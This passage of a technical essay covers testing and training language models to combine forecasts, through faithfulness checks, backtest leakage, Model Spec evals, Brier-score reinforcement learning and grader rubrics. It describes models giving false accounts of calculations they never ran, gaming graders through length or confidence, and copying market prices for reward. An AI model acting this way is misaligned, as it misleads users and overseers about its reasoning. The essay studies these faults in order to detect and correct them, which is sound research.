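Testers can check whether the method a model describes produces the forecast it gave. Suppose a model writes that it averaged the log-odds with weights of 40% for the market, 30% for the statistical model, 20% for the analyst and 10% for the columnist. That method gives 67%. If the model answered 72%, its explanation is false, because rounding can't account for a five-point difference. A program can check thousands of replies this way if the prompt asks for the weights, the formula and any later adjustment in a fixed format.

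A model could pass this check by choosing a number first and then finding weights that reproduce it. To detect that, testers can change one forecast and run the new prompt in a fresh conversation. With the weights above, raising the market forecast from 62% to 75% should raise the answer from 67% to 72%. If the answer stays at 67% and the model reports different weights, the weights probably had little influence on its answer.

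Testers can treat facts in the same way. Suppose a model answers 60% and explains that it ignored the columnist's 90% forecast because the column relies on the statistical model. Testers can then rewrite the column so that the 90% comes from interviews with committee members, keeping the length and tone the same. If the column's reliance on the statistical model was decisive, the answer should rise to about 70%. Testers should also change something irrelevant, such as the name of the newspaper, to see how much the answer moves anyway.

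Such tests are necessary because a model can recognise a fact and still fail to use it. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, studied this with medical trials, which often produce several papers. For three sets of papers, GPT-5.5 had to choose which of two new papers came from an independent trial, and it was right in all ten attempts on each set. But in separate conversations, when it was given a second paper from the original trial and had to judge the combined evidence, it marked that paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts on each set.

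An instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four in five attempts to none in either of two later sets. The study has too few sets to show how common the error is, but it shows that a test has to check whether the relationship between two sources affects the model's combined number, as well as whether the model can identify that relationship when asked.

Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap within single replies. The five models whose reasoning they could read each questioned the impossible confidence interval in at most 30% of replies. When a model questioned the interval, it still endorsed the analyst about half the time or more. In one reply, Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but then estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49% and far from the others' 82%. A grader who read only the warning would have credited the model with careful reasoning.

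Passing these tests doesn't prove that an explanation is complete, because the model may have left out other influences. A true explanation can also fail a test, since if two facts each justify dropping the columnist's forecast, removing one should change nothing. But if the model called that one fact decisive, it was wrong about its own reasoning and so fell short of the honesty standards that developers set.

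### Leakage in tests on past events

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often test models on past events while trying to limit the models to information from before the outcome. This is called backtesting. It goes wrong when later information reaches the model, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways this can happen.

The choice of test questions can give away the answers. Suppose testers in December 2026 collect only questions that have already resolved, and one asks whether a bill will pass by 2030. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the question would still be open. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by using only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the answer.

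Web search is a larger problem, because date filters can let through later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages published before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the opening date for 71% of the questions, and a page that revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

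Some were old pages that their owners had since updated, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others had current headlines in a sidebar or carried the wrong date. A page could also reveal the answer by what it omitted. For a 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

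El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 questions for which Google had returned a page that revealed the answer. A model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than always answering 50%, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, because the researchers chose these 93 for their leaks. But the measured effect is far larger than most differences between methods of combining forecasts, so even a modest number of leaks could determine which method appears best.

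A model may also remember the outcome from its training. Stated training cutoffs are unreliable, so Paleka, Goel and colleagues recommend using questions from after the model's release, or at least a few months after the stated cutoff. Telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. The paper proposes splitting a model's explanation into separate claims and checking the date of each.

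*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead estimates the size of the leakage. It compares a model's errors on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, allowing for how hard the questions were, and then adjusts the score. This is useful when a backtest is the only option, although the adjustment adds uncertainty.

The choice of forecasts can also bias the test. If testers search for old columns after the vote, the top results may be the ones that turned out to be important, which are probably right more often than a typical column. Any track record in the prompt must stop at the forecast date. The cleanest method is to collect the forecasts before the outcome is known, save copies of the pages and record the model's answer immediately. For a bill with a deadline two months away, testers would then wait at most two months for the outcome.

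### What OpenAI's Model Spec Evals can show

The tests described so far concern the number and the reasoning behind it, but a good reply also has to communicate them well. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's public set of tests for how closely a model's replies follow the company's Model Spec. The set has 596 short conversations, each with a brief rubric, that cover 225 specific points of the guidance. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rates each reply's compliance from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply passes if the median rating is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87%.

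A high score is mild evidence that a model follows instructions and is open about uncertainty, but weak evidence that it combines forecasts well. The set has fewer than three conversations per point, and Guo and Wolfe describe it as a low-resolution view based on simple, everyday requests. The grader is also given only one reply at a time, so it can't check whether reversing the order of the sources would have changed the answer, and it has no exact posterior to compare the model's number with. The tests date from March 2026, before OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec.

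The method is still useful for testing how a reply is worded. A rubric for the bill could require the reply to give a single number, show whether it is an average or an estimate, and describe only calculations the model performed. Before using a rubric, Guo and Wolfe's team wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the grader's labels matched. The four replies at the end of the last section could serve as the samples here. If the grader passes the reply with 68.37%, it needs a better rubric or access to a record of what the model calculated.

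## Training a model to combine forecasts well

Developers can correct some of these faults by training the model with feedback from the outcomes of real events, the exact posterior probabilities in invented cases, and a grader's scores for whole replies. They can also have code do the arithmetic, so that training only has to improve how the model judges the sources.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts of real events

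In reinforcement learning, a model gives many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that earned the most. For forecasts, the reward should be a proper scoring rule, which is a score that a forecaster can expect to be best when they report what they believe. The Brier score is one. If a model believes that a bill has probability q of passing and reports p:

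expected Brier score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability p, so the expected score is lowest when p equals the model's own estimate q. If that estimate is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, it would average 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so training would teach the model to exaggerate.

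In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. Its score on 1,265 later questions improved from 0.215 to 0.199. Adding 100,000 machine-generated questions and combining seven forecasts improved the score to 0.190, which was better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1 but well behind the market's 0.151. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

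That model worked from news headlines in its prompt. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model run its own searches during training on 2,113 questions. Its calibration gap fell from 18.5 to 12.8 points. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The test was hard, because the researchers had chosen questions that the market considered open and had hidden the market price. Still, the training seems to have reduced the model's overconfidence more than it improved its ability to predict outcomes.

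When a user supplies the sources, the model mostly needs to turn evidence into a probability, and training on outcomes appears to improve this skill more than it improves search. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same articles to a model before and after such training. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06, on the multi-outcome version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. Replacing the articles with ones the trained model had found improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016.

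### Noisy outcomes

Bills with a 70% chance of passing fail three times in ten, and each failure penalises a good forecast. These penalties balance out over many questions, but a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), upsets the balance. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. It normally also divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation.

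Suppose the true chance that a bill passes is 70% and the model tries forecasts of 68% and 72%. The 72% forecast has a Brier score that is better by 0.024 if the bill passes and worse by 0.056 if it fails. Since 0.7 × 0.024 equals 0.3 × 0.056, these effects cancel on average and the model stays near 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores makes both differences the same size. The higher forecast still scores better 70% of the time, so training pushes the model upwards, even after its forecasts reach 80% or 90%.

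Turtel and colleagues observed this drift. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, only 7.9% were in those ranges, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, which the researchers reduced by penalising such text. Ye and colleagues also found that the division made probabilities too extreme. It hardly changed how often the model's favoured outcome was right, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the problem.

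Asking for forecasts on several dates also gets more from each outcome. When Ye and colleagues trained on about four dates per event instead of one, the Brier score improved from 0.668 to 0.626. Forecasts for the same event share an outcome, so four dates are less useful than four separate events.

### When the list includes a market

A model trained on outcomes can earn a good reward by repeating the market price. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the price, all of the models' forecasts moved towards it. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, against 0.189 for the market, and none reliably beat the market. The researchers therefore hid the price during training, so the model could earn its reward only through research and prior knowledge.

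That solution doesn't suit a model that has to combine forecasts, because the user's list may include a market. Copying the market's forecast is also often nearly right, so scoring the model on outcomes barely penalizes it. If the market gives 62% and the correct probability is 67%, copying worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, which is tiny compared with the noise in outcomes. Rewarding the model for beating the market wouldn't help either, because subtracting the market's score changes the reward for every possible answer to a question by the same amount.

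It is better to include lists on which copying the market price is a serious mistake. The market might be thinly traded, its price might be a month old, or its contract might have a later deadline. If the price is 62% for passage by December and the correct probability of passage by June is 30%, the penalty for copying the price is about 0.10. Other lists should contain an actively traded, current market that deserves most of the weight, or the model may learn to underweight markets in general.

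### Invented cases with exact answers

An invented case can give the model a target of 70% every time, whereas real outcomes would give it 100% seven times in ten and 0% the other three. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested a similar contrast in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then learned which one the user preferred. An ideal Bayesian program, which updated its estimate of the user's preferences after each choice, recommended the right flight 81% of the time by the final round.

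The researchers trained some copies of each model to imitate the correct recommendations and others to imitate the Bayesian program's best guesses, including the wrong ones. They trained the models only on flights but also tested them on hotels and on real products from a shopping site. The table shows how often Google's Gemma 2 9B was right in the final round.

| Training | Flights | Hotels | Shopping |
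|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian program's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The models probably learned more from the guesses because the guesses reflected what the evidence supported at the time. In the early rounds, nobody could have worked out the correct answer from the user's choices. The outcome of a bill is a similar signal, since it depends partly on luck that no forecaster could have foreseen. But these models recommended products and didn't have to state a probability or deal with overlapping sources, so the result only suggests that the same would hold for combining forecasts.

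*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of the flight models. The model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. Its internal activity also represented beliefs about the user's tastes more accurately. Altering these beliefs changed its recommendations, but only partly. Good answers therefore don't prove that a model reasons the way the Bayesian program does.

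Training on exact posteriors one case at a time may not teach a model to ignore repetition. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* trained two small models this way, using seven versions of each invented case. After eight reports that only passed on earlier evidence, their answers drifted by about 1 in log-odds, enough to move a forecast from 67% to 85%.

The researchers then trained fresh copies of the models, this time also teaching them how their answers to the different versions should relate. A repeated report should leave the answer unchanged, and a new observation should move it by the same amount no matter how often other reports have repeated the old observations. Drift fell to about 0.1, and errors in responding to new evidence fell by 41% to 44%. A model could also avoid drift by ignoring every later report, so the researchers compared reports that differed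 only in whether their evidence was new. The models' response to that difference rose from less than a tenth of the correct size to more than three-quarters.

The gains carried over to new topics, new wording and longer chains of reports. When the base rates and track records were unfamiliar, the extra training still improved updates but made the probabilities less accurate. The extra training also used 13 versions of each case instead of seven, which may explain part of its advantage. Every prompt stated which reports were repeats, and the researchers measured the models' preference between "yes" and "no" instead of asking for a probability. They didn't test natural tasks such as reading a columnist's article.

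A model trained on invented cases also learns whatever assumptions their designer built in. If every source is calibrated, the model never learns to discount a columnist who exaggerates. If the sources' evidence is always independent, the model learns to extremize too much.

### Graders and written principles

A numerical target doesn't show whether the model understood the request, labelled its number correctly or invented a track record. To cover these, a developer can write principles such as "count shared evidence once" and "never describe a calculation you didn't run", and explain the reason for each. People then grade sample replies against the principles. The model can learn directly from the good samples, and another model can learn to grade new replies.

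A grader can reward the reasons for a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, had a model grade each stage of a forecaster's research on up to 15 criteria, worth 0 to 2 points each. The criteria covered the search, the treatment of evidence, the reasoning, the basis for the probability and the accuracy of the forecaster's notes. A serious fault, such as a fabricated fact, set the whole score to −1.

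The researchers had earlier examined 150 forecasts on 30 questions. Forecasts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. Thirty questions are too few to establish that such errors are harmless, but the result shows that a single outcome is a poor guide to whether the reasoning was sound.

Training on the grades with the PPO algorithm improved the Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions from 0.192 to 0.151, while a version of GRPO improved it to 0.176. On 126 Polymarket questions, PPO improved the score from 0.162 to 0.147, and the market itself scored 0.134. But when the grader gave one score for the whole process instead of one per stage, PPO made an otherwise untrained model's Polymarket forecasts worse.

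The trained models' responses also became 14% to 24% longer. Chai and colleagues interpret this as more reasoning between searches, but a model could also write more because its grader gives long answers higher scores. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that such grades in general reward something other than the accuracy the developer wants.

Graders may favour confident answers too, and even a slight preference can distort forecasts. Suppose a model's reward is the negative of its Brier score plus a bonus from the grader, and the bonus rises by 0.02 for every ten percentage points in the reported probability. A model whose estimate is 70% would maximise its expected reward by reporting 80%. The developer can prevent this by hiding the probability from the grader and scoring it with code.

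The developer can check whether the grading favours elaborate answers by adding a paragraph of empty technical detail to a good reply and seeing whether its grade rises. The rubric should give points for specific facts, such as noticing that the columnist relied on the statistical model. If it gives points for merely mentioning shared evidence, a model can earn them in every reply without checking whether any sources overlap.

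### Leaving the arithmetic to code

A model that judges sources well may still combine them badly. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the combining to code. A model reads each piece of evidence without seeing the others or a running total, labels how strongly it supports each outcome, and identifies its original source. Code then converts the labels to likelihoods, keeps one item from each group that shares a source, and applies Bayes' rule to the base rate. Anyone can check how much an item mattered by removing it and recalculating.

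The table compares LEAP with alternatives that used the same evidence. The questions included research tasks that already had answers, as well as forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads all the evidence and answers | 0.269 | 18.4 points |
| The same, but given LEAP's base rate | 0.251 | 15.1 points |
| Linear pooling | 0.239 | 11.2 points |
| LEAP | 0.206 | 8.8 points |
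| LEAP without grouping shared sources | 0.230 | 15.8 points |
| LEAP without a base rate | 0.281 | 21.3 points |

Without a base rate, LEAP did worse than asking the model directly. In the main comparison, it improved the Brier score for three of the five models and made almost no difference for the other two.

LEAP keeps one item per group, which discards evidence when sources overlap only partly. It also reads items separately, which would fail with Pettigrew's two historians, because each document matters only when read with the other.

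Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found evidence against this approach. In Murphy's system, a model revises its own probability after each search. Replacing those revisions with Bayes' rule, using likelihoods the model estimated, made the forecasts less accurate. Even an exact calculation can give a poor answer if the model's likelihoods are poor.

The case for using code to combine forecasts is stronger when a user supplies them, because the sources have already given probabilities. The model only has to judge their dates, definitions, reliability and overlap. In preliminary tests, Murphy also found that averaging the forecasts from several runs worked better than having a model read the runs' reasoning and give a final forecast. Qiu and colleagues generally got better recommendations when they asked models what the user preferred and let code choose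 which flight to recommend.

### Rewarding the number and the explanation together

If the reward depends only on the number, training does nothing to discourage false explanations, because a reply earns the same reward whether its explanation is false, honest or missing. If the correct probability is 70%, the reply with the invented Bayesian model, which answered 68.37%, has an expected Brier score less than 0.0003 worse than an answer of 70%.

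Rewarding only the explanation, by contrast, teaches the model to mention base rates, log-odds and correlated errors whether or not they affected its answer. A developer who adds this reward to one for accuracy may get an accurate number with an impressive explanation of a calculation the model didn't do.

The combined forecast should depend on the model's judgments about the supplied forecasts in a way the model can't bypass. Before replying, the model could fill in a short record of which forecasts it kept, how it grouped and weighted them, and why. Code would calculate the combined forecast from that record, and the grader would check the reply against the record. Rewarding the combined forecast would then also train the judgments that produced it.

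The developer can hide the sources' probabilities until the model has set the weights. This makes it harder for the model to choose weights that produce a final probability it has already picked, although an article's tone will often reveal its forecast.

### A possible training mix

| Feedback | What it teaches | What it misses | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posteriors | Counting evidence once, using base rates, moving by the right amount | How real sources behave | 50% |
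| Resolved questions | Calibration and which real sources to trust | Small errors and false explanations | 30% |
| Graded replies | Reading the request and describing the method honestly | Whether the number is accurate | 20% |

Nobody appears to have tested this mix, so the shares are only a starting point. Exact posteriors get the largest share because they are easy to produce and contain no noise. The model should first learn to imitate correct answers to invented cases, then train on all three kinds of feedback, with code doing the arithmetic throughout. If the model's calibration on new real questions gets worse, the invented cases are probably too tidy, and the developer should make them messier or use fewer. The developer should keep the test suite out of training.

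### A training item based on the bill

The user's original list can't have an exact posterior, because nobody knows how the four sources arrived at their forecasts. An invented version can supply that information:

> I want to know how likely a bill is to pass by 30 June. About 40% of comparable bills pass, but a published vote count raises this bill's chance to 70%. Four calibrated sources each started from that 70% and updated on their own evidence, which is independent of the others' evidence given whether the bill passes. The forecasts are now 62% from a prediction market, 80% from a statistical model, 35% from a policy analyst and 90% from a columnist. Give me one number and briefly explain it.

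The target starts from 70%, or 0.85 in log-odds, and adds each source's departure from it:

0.85 − 0.36 + 0.54 − 1.47 + 1.35 = 0.91, which is 71%

The model should train on this item together with its variants. The last column shows what a model would answer if it simply averaged the log-odds of every forecast it saw.

| Version | Target | Simple log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 70% |
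| Sources in reverse order | 71% | 70% |
| The column appears twice | 71% | 76% |
| A second columnist with new evidence also says 90% | 91% | 76% |
| The columnist only exaggerated the model's forecast | 39% | 70% |
| No vote count, and all four started from 40% | 99% | 70% |

Averaging the forecasts gives almost the right answer on the original version, so training on that version alone would teach the model very little. On the version with the exaggerating columnist, the average is off by 31 points, a squared error of about 0.10.

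The reward for each reply has four parts:

- Code measures the squared distance between the number and the target.
- Code checks that the model's record produces the number in the reply.
- The grader checks that the reply gives one number, calls it an estimate and mentions the fact that mattered most.
- Any claim without a basis in the prompt or the record, such as an invented track record, replaces the whole reward with −1.

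For the exaggerating columnist, a reply that should earn full marks is:

> I estimate about 39%. The columnist's 90% only restates the statistical model's forecast, so I left it out and added the other three sources' evidence to the vote count.

The answer "About 39%, after adjusting all four forecasts for their correlation" should fail even though the number is right, because the record shows that the model left out the columnist's forecast and didn't adjust for correlation.

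The set also needs a version without the sentence about the vote count and the sources' evidence, since real users rarely provide one. Otherwise, the model may learn to treat every list as independent evidence and answer 99% when it should stay near 70%. That version has no exact target, but the grader can check whether the reply states how much it assumes the sources' evidence overlaps. The model has to learn from resolved questions how far to move its forecast.
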